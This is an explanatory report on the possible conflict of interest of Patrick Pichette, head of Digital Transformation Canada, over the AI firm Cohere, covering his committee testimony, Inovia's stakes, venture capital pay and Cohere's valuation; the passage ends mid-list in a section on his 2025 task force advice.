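# Patrick Pichette, Cohere and conflict of interest at Canada's digital agency

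## Who is Patrick Pichette, and what does his agency do?

On 19 November 2026, a committee of Canada's House of Commons questioned Patrick Pichette, the head of a new federal technology agency, about his ties to Cohere, a Toronto company that sells artificial intelligence (AI) to businesses and governments. Pichette had sat on Cohere's board, and Inovia Capital, the Montreal venture capital firm where he was a partner, had invested in it. He told the members of Parliament (MPs) that he had cut his ties with Cohere and would stay out of government business involving it, as McIntyre reported in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (2026).

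Pichette's agency, Digital Transformation Canada (DTC), builds, buys and runs technology for the federal government. Part of its job is to use federal purchases to help Canadian AI companies grow, and Cohere is an obvious candidate. Three weeks before the hearing, the government announced that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. An office holder has a conflict of interest when his official decisions could further a private interest, such as the value of his own investments. Conservative MPs wanted to know whether Pichette still had a conflict.

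### Pichette's career

Pichette has worked in finance, technology and corporate management for more than 30 years. The Prime Minister of Canada released *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026) on 3 September, the day of Pichette's appointment. It describes him as a Rhodes Scholar and a former senior executive at the consulting firm McKinsey and at two telecommunications companies, Sprint Canada and Bell Canada. He held those jobs before joining Google as chief financial officer in 2008.

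He held the Google post until 2015. According to Lexpert's *Ex-Google CFO Patrick Pichette to lead Digital Transformation Canada*, he sat on the executive committee, worked on mergers and acquisitions, and helped develop the Alphabet structure, which made Google a subsidiary of a holding company. He also chaired Twitter's board before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

Pichette's link to Cohere comes from his next job, as a partner at the venture capital firm Inovia. He spent more than eight years there, according to BetaKit's *Feds appoint Patrick Pichette CEO of new digital transformation agency*. Venture capital firms raise money from outside investors, buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them later at a profit. Their partners choose the companies and often join the companies' boards. Pichette led investments from Inovia's growth funds in Cohere, Hopper (a travel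 company) and Wealthsimple (a financial technology company), Hemmadi reported in *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency* (2026). He joined Cohere's board in 2025 and left it in September 2026. When he was appointed to the agency, Inovia confirmed that he had resigned from the firm and given up all his board seats.

Every job in Pichette's official biography is in the private sector, but he already had connections to the government that hired him. In 2025 he was one of more than two dozen technology executives on a task force that advised Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, on the national AI strategy. In April 2026 he spoke on a panel about the economy at the Liberal Party's convention in Montreal. Leslyn Lewis, who speaks for the Conservatives on digital government, called him a "well-connected Liberal executive" in a party statement and said that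 he had given the maximum legal donation to Mark Carney's campaign for the Liberal leadership in early 2025. A donation and a panel appearance are evidence of political sympathy, but they have no bearing on whether he could profit from a federal decision, which is the question the conflict-of-interest rules address.

Pichette told the committee that his salary is $1 a year, according to The Canadian Press' *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026).

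### Cohere

Cohere makes large language models, the type of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Trained on very large amounts of text, these models can draft, summarise, translate and answer questions. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive, co-founded the company in Toronto in 2019. Cohere has tried to set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic by focusing more on businesses and governments than on consumers, according to AFP's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026).

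Cohere offers governments what the industry calls "sovereign AI", a model that the customer runs on its own systems. More commonly, customers send their text over the internet to computers that the AI company owns or rents, so they have to trust the company with their data and accept whatever changes it makes to the model. With Cohere's approach, a tax agency could have the model read taxpayers' files without sending them outside the agency, and it would decide who has access and when to update the software.

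"Sovereign" can also refer to the supplier's nationality. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, described the federal investment as a big step toward digital sovereignty because Cohere is a homegrown company that wants to compete with American and Chinese rivals. But a department could keep its data in Canada without buying from a Canadian firm, because American and Chinese developers also publish models that anyone can download and run on their own servers. The case for choosing Cohere therefore depends on its quality and service, or on the value of having a Canadian supplier.

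Pichette told the committee that Canada is "very dependent on U.S. companies today" and needs more control over its data and over who runs its infrastructure (Morrison, 2026, *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly*). The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union for federal professionals, doubts that using a Canadian supplier is enough to solve this problem. In *Privatization with a Canadian Flag*, the union says that Cohere earns 90% of its revenue outside Canada and warns that work with the company could lead to the outsourcing of public services.

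If the union's figure is right, most of Cohere's business by value is with foreign customers. The British government is a customer or partner, under an agreement that the union says covers hiring and defence. Cohere's relationship with the Canadian government began with a memorandum of understanding, the first of its kind according to a House of Commons transcript. Such a memorandum normally records an intention to work together and commits nobody to buy anything. PIPSC complains that the government has kept the scope of this one from the public. Hemmadi reported that by September 2026 Ottawa had made some small purchases from Cohere as part of pilot programs or tests.

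Those orders are tiny compared with Cohere's valuation, which was $35.7 billion in the financing that Ottawa joined in October 2026 (McIntyre, 2026, *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada's government takes a stake*). A federal contract may be worth more to Cohere as a recommendation to other governments than as income. Gomez welcomed the choice of his former board member to run DTC, writing on X that Pichette was "the perfect person to lead it".

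### Digital Transformation Canada

The idea for the agency predates Pichette's appointment. Carney's Liberals proposed an Office of Digital Transformation in the spring 2025 election campaign. In the federal budget that November, the government promised that the office would remove obstacles to selling to the government and use private-sector expertise to "hasten AI adoption". The government published its AI strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026 and launched the office under its present name three months later.

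DTC largely combines existing parts of the government. The biggest is Shared Services Canada, the department that has long run the government's information technology. Its former head, the career public servant Scott Jones, left to lead the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency. DTC also includes the Canadian Digital Service, which develops online services and was part of Employment and Social Development Canada. It takes on other functions from the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees spending and management across government, and from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's central buyer.

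DTC inherits people who build software as well as people who buy it. In June 2026 the Canadian Digital Service (2026) announced that Canada had joined the Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-endorsed initiative that promotes technology countries can share and reuse. The federal government has also wanted to build more of its own AI tools, partly because many public servants were already using ChatGPT and other commercial products without authorization, as The Logic reported. When a department needs an AI assistant, the agency may have to choose between building one, adapting a free one and paying a company such as Cohere.

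Pichette reports to Joël Lightbound, whose full title is Minister of Government Transformation, Public Works and Procurement. The Prime Minister of Canada's release sets the agency three priorities:

- to expand shared technology across government, cutting duplication and cost, making better use of AI and strengthening Canada's control over its digital systems;
- to give public servants more modern and secure tools, with less paperwork;
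- to use federal purchasing power to help Canadian digital and AI companies test, expand and sell new technology.

The public will notice the first of these most. Lightbound has complained that federal websites have too many forms and passwords. He cited the auditor general's 2024 finding that federal portals had 90 ways to sign in, and said Canada is the only G7 country without a single entry point. Pichette has said he will start with the services that handle the most transactions. The 2026 budget set aside about $1 billion over five years for technology projects of this kind.

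His past matters because of the priority on purchasing power. The national AI strategy commits Ottawa to act as a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, meaning a large early buyer whose contracts help a young company grow by providing revenue, practice in meeting a demanding client's needs, and a reference to show other buyers. Canadian startups have long said that they cannot get such contracts because federal purchasing involves too much paperwork and favours large multinationals. Hemmadi noted that earlier programs to fix this have failed or suffered cuts.

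An anchor customer wants both the best product for its money and growth for its supplier, and these aims can conflict. It may have reason to accept a higher price or a less proven product than an ordinary government buyer would. The official release promises both value for taxpayers and support for Canadian innovation, but it gives no rule for choosing between them when the best offer comes from abroad. The people in charge must therefore rely heavily on their own judgment, so an interest in one of the competing companies would matter more here than in a contest decided on price alone.

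Carney has built other agencies the same way, by taking a file that several departments share, or that Ottawa has handled badly, and giving it to a prominent outsider. He gave the Major Projects Office to Dawn Farrell, the chair of the pipeline company Trans Mountain, and the Defence Investment Agency to Doug Guzman, an executive at the bank RBC. Lewis counts DTC as Carney's thirteenth new bureaucracy. The government argues that it needs such appointments because it lacks commercial and technical skill. But people with the right experience tend to arrive with investments, former colleagues and, sometimes, an employer to go back to.

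Ties to private companies will be common among DTC's recruits. On 3 December the agency announced that its second prominent recruit, Diederik van Liere, the former chief technology officer of Wealthsimple, would become its chief product and technology officer, as McLauchlan reported in *Feds hire Wealthsimple CTO for executive role at Digital Transformation Canada* (2026). Van Liere is joining through a federal program of temporary assignments, and said that he would give up his daily work at Wealthsimple but remain at the company. Pichette led Inovia's investment in Wealthsimple, among other companies. DTC also plans its own fellowship scheme for short-term experts from the private sector, including specialists in advanced AI.

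Parliament has not yet passed the legislation to establish DTC, which the government included in its Budget Implementation Act, the bill that carries out budget measures. By 30 November the bill had passed only first reading, its formal introduction before debate. DTC had then been at work for almost three months, and MPs could still seek changes to its legal design.

### What a Commons committee can do

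The Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (OGGO), a group of MPs that examines federal spending and administration, questioned Pichette. Under House of Commons rules, such committees can send for persons, papers and records. OGGO usually invites witnesses, and it can summon those who refuse. If someone still stays away or withholds a document, the committee cannot punish them itself and has to report the matter to the full House.

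When MPs sought contract documents about the carmaker Stellantis, the federal industry department, ISED, prepared a redacted version, and the company agreed to its release with safeguards on how the committee would handle it. MPs who ask for federal agreements with Cohere could face similar limits, since a private company will want to protect its prices and technical details.

A committee can also publish findings and recommendations, and ask the government for a formal response. The House may then debate them. In October 2025, according to openparliament.ca (2025), MPs debated a report by the separate Ethics Committee that proposed a review of the Conflict of Interest Act. Conservative and Bloc Québécois members questioned whether blind trusts work, while Liberals questioned the report's timing. Such a report can put pressure on a government, but the government does not have to follow it.

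OGGO cannot decide whether Pichette has broken the ethics rules or order him to sell an investment. The Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, is responsible for applying the Conflict of Interest Act. For example, Carney's chief of staff told a committee that the Commissioner had determined which safeguards suited the Prime Minister's holdings, according to a transcript from Government of Canada Publications.

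A hearing can still make the Commissioner's reasoning public. MPs questioned the minister François-Philippe Champagne about Alto, the high-speed rail corporation, where someone close to him worked. Commissioner Konrad von Finckenstein later appeared before the same committee. He largely supported the minister's account and called the minister's role "simply too remote" to further that employee's private interest, paNOW reported. The MPs could publicly dispute his conclusion but could not replace it with their own.

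## What did MPs ask him, and what did he answer?

Pichette appeared before the government operations committee on Thursday, 19 November 2026, eleven weeks after his appointment. The Conservatives had been pressing the government about Cohere for most of that month. On 2 November, four days after Ottawa announced its investment, they were calling for the terms of the deal and asking why the government had needed to invest at all (McIntyre, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, 2026). At the committee, they could question Pichette, who had sat on Cohere's board during the summer and now ran an agency that might buy from it.

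Press coverage of the hearing focused on the Conservatives, who asked whether Pichette stood to benefit from federal support for the company. The Canadian Press wrote that MPs "grilled" him about Cohere and Inovia, without naming any of them. McIntyre named one questioner, the Conservative Dan Mazier, who raised Pichette's 2025 advice to the government.

### His answers

Inovia had already confirmed some of what Pichette told the committee. Much of the rest depends on his word.

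| Subject | What he told the committee | Evidence beyond his word |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's board | He joined in 2025 and left in September 2026. | Inovia told BetaKit in September that he had given up all his board seats. |
| Contact with Cohere | He has had none since he left the board. | None |
| Job at Inovia | He has resigned as a partner but remains a "passive shareholder". | Inovia confirmed the resignation. |
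| Blind trust | His Inovia investments will go into one "in the coming weeks". | Inovia described the same plan in September. |
| Inovia's stake in Cohere | He does not know whether the firm still has one. | Cohere's October financing named Inovia as an investor. |
| Federal investment in Cohere | He knew about the talks in the summer, before he took the job. | None, though a director would normally know. |
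| Inovia's latest investment in Cohere | He had no part in it. | He left Inovia eight weeks before the announcement, which is consistent with his answer but does not prove it. |
| DTC's decisions on Cohere | The agency's new chief operating officer will take them. | None |
| Ethics Commissioner | He is working closely with the Commissioner. | None |
| Pay | His salary is $1 a year, and he will give a government stipend to charity. | None |

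### Does Inovia still own part of Cohere?

Pichette said that he had "cut all ties" with Cohere. That describes his board seat and his contact with the company, but he still has investments with Inovia, which has invested in Cohere, so some of his wealth may depend on how well Cohere does. He also called himself a "passive" shareholder. Passive shareholders have no say in running a business, but they gain as much per share as active ones when its value rises.

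Pichette told MPs that he had no view into his Inovia investments and no idea whether the firm was still invested in Cohere, McIntyre reported. Three weeks before the hearing, Cohere had publicly named Inovia as a participant in its $7 billion financing round. Inovia had also co-led the previous round, in September 2025, when Pichette was a partner.

The federal government joined the same October round. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) called the federal stake "a commercial investment" and presented it alongside money from private investors, including the chipmaker NVIDIA. Pichette's former firm and his new employer were both backing Cohere in that round. As head of a federal technology agency, he almost certainly knew about the deal, although he may not have read the list of investors.

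His answer could still be literally true. He may no longer receive reports from Inovia, and McIntyre described the round as planned, so the firm may not yet have paid for its new shares by 19 November. But Inovia would still own its earlier shares unless it had sold them, and a firm about to invest more in a company has little reason to sell. The public evidence suggests that Inovia still had a stake in Cohere when Pichette testified.

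MPs most needed to know which Inovia funds Pichette has an interest in, and whether those funds own Cohere shares. A venture capital firm usually runs several funds, and they do not all invest in the same companies. Pichette could have said which funds he has an interest in without knowing about Inovia's recent trades.

The timing of the blind trust also weakens his answer. A blind trust is supposed to keep its owner from knowing what it holds, but on 19 November he was still setting his up. Inovia had told BetaKit about the plan when the government announced his appointment. For his first eleven weeks in charge of DTC, no trust prevented him from learning what his Inovia investments contained. If he did not know, either he had not asked or Inovia had not told him.

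### What did he know about the federal investment?

Pichette's most significant admission was that he had known over the summer that Cohere and the federal government were discussing an investment. His knowledge is unsurprising, because he was on Cohere's board until September and companies normally tell their directors about a financing of this size. It also does not show that he influenced the government's decision to invest.

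Pichette could foresee the conflict when he accepted the job, because he knew that the government might soon become a shareholder in Cohere, which he helped to oversee and his firm had backed. He and the government therefore had reason to set up the blind trust, and to decide who would handle Cohere's business with DTC, before he started work. The trust, at least, was still unfinished in late November.

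Conservative MPs could also ask how much his recruitment overlapped with the investment talks. If officials were discussing the DTC job with him while Cohere was negotiating with Ottawa, he was a Cohere director and a prospective government employee during the negotiations. The date the government first approached him would show whether that happened, and for how long.

Pichette denied any involvement in Inovia's latest investment in Cohere. The dates give his denial some support, since he had left the firm by the October announcement. But large financings can take months to arrange, and he was still an Inovia partner during the summer, when he knew Cohere was talking to at least one major investor. Inovia may have begun considering its share of the round before he left. The firm's records of who worked on the investment and who approved it would be better evidence than his resignation date.

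### Who will decide on Cohere, and why did Mazier raise the 2025 advice?

Mazier asked about Pichette's November 2025 submission to the task force on the national AI strategy. In it, Pichette urged Ottawa to make Cohere a national champion and give it large contracts. Inovia had jointly led an investment in the company two months earlier. Pichette now runs the agency responsible for buying more from Canadian AI companies.

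The submission raises a concern that a blind trust cannot address. Even if Pichette sold everything he has in Inovia, he would still be on record as believing that Cohere deserves federal business. Holding that view is not improper. Governments often appoint people because they agree with their ideas, and buying from Canadian AI firms was already federal policy by September. But a company bidding against Cohere for a DTC contract could reasonably doubt that the head of the agency had an open mind.

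Pichette responded to both concerns, about his investments and his opinion, by saying he would stay out of decisions on Cohere. According to McIntyre, DTC's new chief operating officer will make them instead. This goes further than the trust because it removes Pichette from the decisions, whatever his reasons for favouring the company. It also gives them to someone who would ordinarily report to him.

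Pichette's $1 salary matters less, because the MPs were asking about his investments. A small rise in the value of a large holding can be worth more than a senior official's annual salary, so giving up the salary does not reduce that kind of conflict. If his account is right, he did not take the job for the pay, and taxpayers are getting an experienced executive cheaply. The Canadian Press did not report the size of the stipend or name the charity that will receive it.

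### The dispute over his appointment

The Conservatives had objected to Pichette well before the hearing. In her September statement, Lewis, the party's digital government critic, said that he came from a firm that makes its money from AI and software startups, and that this raised "important questions around potential conflicts of interest". She did not mention Cohere, and her objection applied to any company that Inovia had invested in and that DTC might buy from. The federal investment in October gave her party a particular company and a large sum to ask about.

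Most of Lewis's statement was about patronage. She cited Pichette's donation to Carney's leadership campaign and his time at McKinsey, where he had been a colleague of Dominic Barton. Carney had recently made Barton chair of Invest in Canada, the federal agency that seeks foreign investment. Lewis also said the auditor general had found that rules were broken in 90% of $200 million in federal contracts with McKinsey. She did not claim that Pichette was involved in those contracts, and he had left the firm before he joined Google in 2008.

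Her point about the Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation is closer to the subject of the hearing, because it concerns whether Pichette used a position in one organization to help another. He sat on the board of the foundation, a charity named after the former prime minister, and chaired it for more than two years. According to Lewis, people asked at the time about his role in securing a US$25,000 sponsorship for it from Google, his employer. Lewis reported no finding against him, and the money went to the foundation.

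The government defended the appointment by citing Pichette's experience. Prime Minister Carney said in his announcement that Pichette would bring "world-class expertise in digital transformation, innovation, and organisational change". Lightbound, the minister in charge of DTC, said the goal was to bring the country's best technologists together to work with the public service.

Lewis had not questioned Pichette's competence. The government's announcement listed Pichette's earlier corporate jobs but not his investments. It did not mention Inovia, his most recent employer, or Cohere, though this was the part of his career most likely to cause a conflict. A sentence on the planned trust and his withdrawal from Cohere's business would have answered some of the Conservatives' questions eleven weeks earlier.

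The two sides did disagree directly about bringing business people into government. Lewis warned against "embedding corporate insiders into the civil service" and cited the McKinsey contracts as an example of what can go wrong. The government said DTC's short-term fellows would pass on their knowledge so that public servants could judge and buy new technology themselves. If that works, departments should need less outside help over time.

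### What followed in the House

When Pichette testified, the government was already facing questions about other possible conflicts. In mid-November, Carney had asked the Ethics Commissioner for a conflict-of-interest screen, in which other officials intercept files before they reach a conflicted office holder. Walsh's *PM Carney asks ethics watchdog to impose conflict-of-interest screen* (2026) reported that it was to cover Carney's close friend Dan Goldberg, who runs Telesat, a satellite company that does extensive work with the federal government. Four days after the hearing, Walsh's *Federal government awards $2.2 million to AI minister’s brother* (2026) reported that the government had awarded the money to a company run by Jordan Solomon, the AI minister's brother.

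The Conservatives put these cases together on 26 November in Question Period, the daily session in which MPs question the government. Three of them raised Cohere: Gabriel Hardy, Andrew Lawton and Jeremy Patzer. A summary by a parliamentary journalist, Smith (2026), in *QP*, gives the government's replies:

- Jill McKnight told Hardy that Cohere would create jobs in Canada. Smith found it mysterious that she was the one to answer.
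- John Zerucelli accused Lawton of looking for social media clips while betraying workers by voting against Bill C-39, a government bill that includes powers to expropriate land.
- Taleeb Noormohamed said that Canadians want to back Canadian champions.
- Corey Hogan told Patzer that the Conservatives just wanted to oppose.

According to Smith's summary, none of the replies addressed the alleged conflict. The government gave better answers on other files that day. Asked about the unpaid role of Carney's wife as oceans envoy, Joanne Thompson said the Ethics Commissioner had cleared it. Steven MacKinnon said the award to Solomon's brother had followed all the rules. Ministers could have mentioned Pichette's promise to stay out of Cohere's business, or his work with the Commissioner, but apparently none did.

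It is less clear whose conflict the Conservatives meant. Hardy brought up Cohere right after accusing Carney of a conflict over Telesat, and Smith's summary does not mention Pichette. The party may have gained more from the hearing to use against the Prime Minister than against the head of DTC. The Bloc Québécois opened with questions about the expropriation of land for Alto, the high-speed rail project.

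Smith scorned this line of attack, writing that the Conservatives had turned to "perceived (or otherwise invented) conflicts of interest" after the House defeated their motion on immigration. He may well be right about their motives, but a party can raise a real conflict for tactical reasons. Carney himself had thought his friendship with Goldberg serious enough to ask for a conflict-of-interest screen.

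The accusations continued, with the emphasis on Carney. On 2 December the Conservative MP Roman Baber accused the government of corruption over the envoy role, a $2.3 billion bailout of Telesat, and heat pump subsidies that he linked to Brookfield, the investment company Carney chaired before entering politics. No minister responded, according to Palliser Post's *Conservative MP alleges corruption in PM appointments and contracts* (2026).

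## What were his ties to Cohere, and could he still gain from them?

Pichette has left Cohere's board and resigned from Inovia, but he told MPs that he is still a "passive shareholder" in Inovia. If that gives him a share of the funds that own Cohere stock, he makes money when the company's value rises. Cohere's value has nearly tripled since he joined the board.

### Inovia's investments in Cohere

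Startups raise money in rounds, and in each round the investors agree on a value for the whole company. Inovia has invested in every Cohere round since 2023.

| Date | Event | Value of Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Inovia leads the US$270 million Series C | – |
| July 2024 | Inovia joins the US$500 million Series D | US$5.5 billion |
| August 2025 | Inovia and Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm, lead a US$500 million round | US$6.8 billion |
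| September 2025 | Two other investors add US$100 million to that round | About US$7 billion |
| October 2026 | Inovia joins the Series E, which could reach $7 billion | $35.7 billion, if Cohere raises the full amount |

Pichette was a partner at Inovia when it invested in Cohere in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but he does not seem to have started the relationship. Inovia's *About Cohere* traces it to Steve Woods, who met Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst in 2016 while working at Google. Woods joined Inovia in 2021. He visited Cohere's offices in March 2022 with a colleague, Kory Jeffrey, and that November they raised the idea of Inovia leading the Series C. The page lists Woods, Jeffrey and Noah Nagle as the investment team, but not Pichette.

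That need not contradict Hemmadi's report that Pichette led the investments from Inovia's growth funds, which back companies already selling at some scale. Woods and Jeffrey may have brought Cohere to Inovia, and Pichette may have taken charge once the company was big enough for a growth fund. Inovia's 2025 investment came from its latest growth fund, of US$350 million, according to Hemmadi's *Cohere raises US$500M at US$6.8B valuation to fuel its AI agent push* (2025). Speaking for Inovia on that deal, Pichette said the fund looked for "Canadian companies that can be truly international champions" and praised Cohere for making money on every contract.

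It matters which fund bought the shares, because venture firms usually divide profits fund by fund. A partner can have a large share of one fund's profits and none of another's.

Inovia and Radical led Cohere's funding round in August 2025, at a valuation of US$6.8 billion. McIntyre dates that round to September and puts the valuation at US$7 billion. The money raised in September came from Nexxus Capital Management and the Business Development Bank of Canada, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). Adding their US$100 million to the August valuation gives US$6.9 billion, so the share price probably changed very little between the two. The federal government owns the development bank, so a federal body had invested in Cohere a year before Ottawa announced its own stake.

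Inovia took part in the October 2026 round, but press reports did not give the amount it invested or identify the fund it used. They did give amounts for the federal government and for Schwarz Group, the German retailer that led the round.

### The board seat

Pichette got his seat on Cohere's board because Inovia had invested. Hemmadi reported in August 2025 that Pichette was joining the board as part of the deal, and the funding announcement on the website of PSP Investments, another Cohere backer, introduced him as an Inovia partner who would become a director. Lead investors often negotiate a seat to monitor their investment. But a director owes loyalty to the company, sees its accounts and plans, and votes on its biggest decisions.

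He kept the seat for about a year. During that time, Cohere agreed to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer, and Schwarz Group promised about US$600 million towards the funding round that Ottawa later joined. Komo's online company profile, *How much has Cohere raised?*, dates both to April 2026. As a director, Pichette would normally have had a say in them.

Startups often pay independent directors in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. If Pichette received options in 2025, when Cohere was worth about a third of what it is now, they could be very valuable. Directors who represent an investment firm often get neither, since their firm already has a stake, and some firms make their partners hand over to the firm anything they do get.

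Neither Pichette nor Cohere appears to have said publicly whether he held shares or options as a director. The Canadian Press quoted him as saying he had "cut all ties" with the company. That statement would be badly misleading if he still had shares or options, but it does not prove that he has none.

### How venture capital partners make money

A venture capital firm often takes ten years or more to invest a fund's money, sell the shares it bought and return the proceeds. During that time, its partners can earn management fees, returns on their own investments in the fund and carried interest.

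The firm charges the fund an annual management fee, commonly about 2% of the money investors have committed, to cover salaries, rent and other running costs. A partner who resigns gives up his salary, so he normally stops receiving income from the fee. He may still receive some if he owns part of the firm and the firm pays its owners whatever is left of the fee.

Outside investors usually expect the partners to invest some of their own money in the fund. That money normally stays there when a partner leaves. Shares in a fund do not trade on a stock exchange, and anyone who wants to sell early generally needs the firm's consent and may have to accept a low price.

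Partners also tend to promise a sum at the start and pay it in gradually as the fund invests. If Pichette had promised money to the fund that Inovia used in October, some of it may have gone into Cohere after he became a federal official. He could truthfully say that he had no part in the decision to invest, because the firm would have made it.

Carried interest is usually a partner's largest potential gain. It is a share of the fund's profits, typically 20%, paid to the people who run the fund after the outside investors have got their money back, often with a minimum return on top. The firm divides it among the partners, who commonly earn their shares over several years. A partner who leaves on good terms generally keeps what he has earned by then, but he isn't paid until the fund sells its companies.

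Prime Minister Carney has an arrangement of this kind with his former company, Brookfield. A Brookfield executive told MPs that Carney is still entitled to carried interest from a fund that will mature in 2032 or 2034, according to Unpublished's *Brookfield executive grilled by MPs on Carney's performance pay, firm's tax record*. He has no such right in two other funds he helped create, because Brookfield was still setting them up when he left. The executive disputed an MP's claim that Carney stood to make millions, calling it "certainly not a fact".

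If Inovia's terms were similar to Brookfield's, Pichette would have kept carried interest in the funds that owned Cohere shares while he was a partner. He would probably have none in the US$200 million fund that Inovia raised in October 2026, six weeks after he left. But Inovia may have different rules, and Brookfield is a much larger firm that mostly buys other kinds of assets.

### What "passive shareholder" could mean

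Taken literally, Pichette's phrase means that he owns shares in the management firm, which employs the partners and runs the funds. Funds are normally partnerships, so their investors are not strictly shareholders. The owners of a management firm receive its profits from fees. Depending on the firm's rules, they may also get some of the carried interest, including from funds raised after they stop working there.

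If he owns shares only in the management firm, and they give him no right to carried interest, he would benefit from Cohere's success indirectly. A big success for Cohere would help Inovia raise more money for its next funds and collect more in fees, which would make the firm more valuable. The benefit is real but fairly remote, and it would also depend on Inovia's other investments.

He may have been using the word loosely. McIntyre wrote that Pichette's Inovia investments "include investments in Cohere", which would mean that he has a share of at least one fund that holds Cohere stock. If so, a rise in Cohere's value would directly increase his wealth. After more than eight years as a partner, he could easily have both a stake in the firm and money in several of its funds.

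"Passive" does not help to decide between these readings, since a former partner would have no say in Inovia's decisions in either position.

### How much has Cohere's value risen?

Cohere's latest value, $35.7 billion, is more than three and a half times its 2025 value of US$7 billion, or about $9.8 billion. This conversion uses the exchange rate of about 71 US cents to the Canadian dollar implied by *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026), which values Ottawa's investment of up to $1.6 billion at about US$1.14 billion.

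People who owned shares in 2025 have done slightly less well than that, because the $35.7 billion includes money from the new round. Cohere was valued at US$20.5 billion before that money, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026). Cohere's chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, said the US$20.5 billion excludes the money raised in the round, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社 in *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026).

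The two valuations agree. US$20.5 billion is about $28.8 billion, and Cohere's own figure of $35.7 billion, minus the $7 billion it hopes to raise, leaves $28.7 billion for the existing shareholders. That is about 2.9 times what the company was worth after the 2025 round.

Cohere (2026) described the October announcement as an initial close, meaning it had completed only part of the round. It would not tell reporters how much it had secured, though Chadwick said the first close included "most of it". Until the rest arrives, the company is worth somewhat less than $35.7 billion. This doesn't affect the 2.9 figure, which is based on Cohere's value before any of the new money came in.

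The merger with Aleph Alpha may reduce the gain on each share. If Cohere pays for it with new shares, Aleph Alpha's owners will have a claim on part of the $28.7 billion. Komo's profile put the combined company's value at about US$20 billion in April, close to the value before new money in October, so the October figure probably already includes Aleph Alpha. If Aleph Alpha's owners received a tenth of the combined company, the earlier shareholders would have $25.8 billion between them, and their shares would have risen about 2.6 times.

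If the April figure is right, investors had already agreed to most of the rise six months before Ottawa announced its stake, and while Pichette was a director. Cohere also told reporters that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, had grown by more than 165% in the year to September 2026. Federal support may have helped Cohere complete the round, but there is little sign that Ottawa's money created earlier investors' gain.

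All of these are paper values, calculated by multiplying the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares. But new investors often get better terms than old ones, such as the right to be repaid first if the company fails. Nobody can be sure what Inovia's shares would fetch until it sells some.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the rise in Cohere's value. A venture fund puts $100 million into Cohere in the 2025 round. The people who run the fund receive 20% of its profits as carried interest, and one partner is entitled to a tenth of that.

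| | No new shares for Aleph Alpha | Aleph Alpha's owners get a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's investment | $100 million | $100 million |
| Its value in October 2026 | $290 million | $260 million |
| Profit | $190 million | $160 million |
| Carried interest (20%) | $38 million | $32 million |
| The partner's tenth | $3.8 million | $3.2 million |

If $1 million of the original investment was the partner's own money, that would now be worth another $2.9 million, or $2.6 million with the merger shares.

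The example is fairly generous. An investment of $100 million would use up about a fifth of a fund the size of Inovia's latest growth fund, which is a lot to risk on one company. Half the investment would produce half the carried interest. Many funds also calculate carried interest on all their investments together, so losses on other companies could reduce the partner's payment or eliminate it. However, shares that Inovia bought in 2023 or 2024, when Cohere was cheaper, would have gained more than those in the example.

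Pichette's federal decisions can affect only Cohere's future value. If a large government contract raised that value by a further 10%, then, ignoring the merger, the fund's stake would grow by $29 million, the carried interest by $5.8 million and the partner's share of it by $580,000. His own savings in Cohere would grow by $290,000, so he would be $870,000 better off on paper.

An ordinary software contract would not raise Cohere's value by 10%, which is about $3 billion and far more than Ottawa is likely to spend on a single AI product. But investors might react strongly if the whole federal government adopted Cohere's models and other countries took that as a recommendation. Even a 1% rise would bring the partner in the example $87,000.

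### Which of these gains could Pichette still receive?

Pichette's salary from Inovia should have ended with his job, but he has acknowledged keeping an ownership stake in the firm. If McIntyre's description is accurate, that stake gives him some financial exposure to Cohere. The size of his stake is unknown, and it could be worth a few thousand dollars or many millions.

The biggest gap in what he has disclosed is carried interest. Neither he nor the firm appears to have said whether he kept any when he resigned. A person can be entitled to carried interest without having invested anything, so it may not be part of what he meant by being a shareholder, or of the "Inovia investments" that he is putting into a blind trust. Given how venture firms usually treat partners who leave on good terms, it would be surprising if he had kept none.

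The trust will not take these gains away from him, because a trustee manages assets for the owner's benefit. He will also know more about what it holds than he would if it held ordinary stocks. A trustee can quickly sell shares in a public company without telling the owner, but may be unable to sell a stake in a venture fund for years. Pichette knows what Inovia's funds owned when he left, and he can follow how Cohere is doing in the news.

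## What did he advise Ottawa to do for Cohere, and did Ottawa do it?

In November 2025, Pichette advised the federal government to declare Cohere the country's "national LLM champion" (an LLM is a large language model) and to give it very large contracts. Ottawa has since adopted policies close to several of his recommendations. But ministers had announced the most important of those policies before he wrote, so the resemblance is weak evidence of his influence.

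### The AI Strategy Task Force

Pichette gave this advice as a member of the AI Strategy Task Force. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, announced in September 2025 that he would ask 20 business and civil society leaders to help update the national AI strategy, according to The Logic's *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy*. He named 26 members on 26 September, and the group later grew to 28. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders* that the members had 30 days to consult their professional networks and make proposals.

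The government divided the members among eight themes, which ranged from research to security. ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force* lists Pichette under "Scaling our champions and attracting investment", with three others:

- Ajay Agrawal, a University of Toronto professor who founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a program for startups;
- Sonia Sennik, the lab's chief executive;
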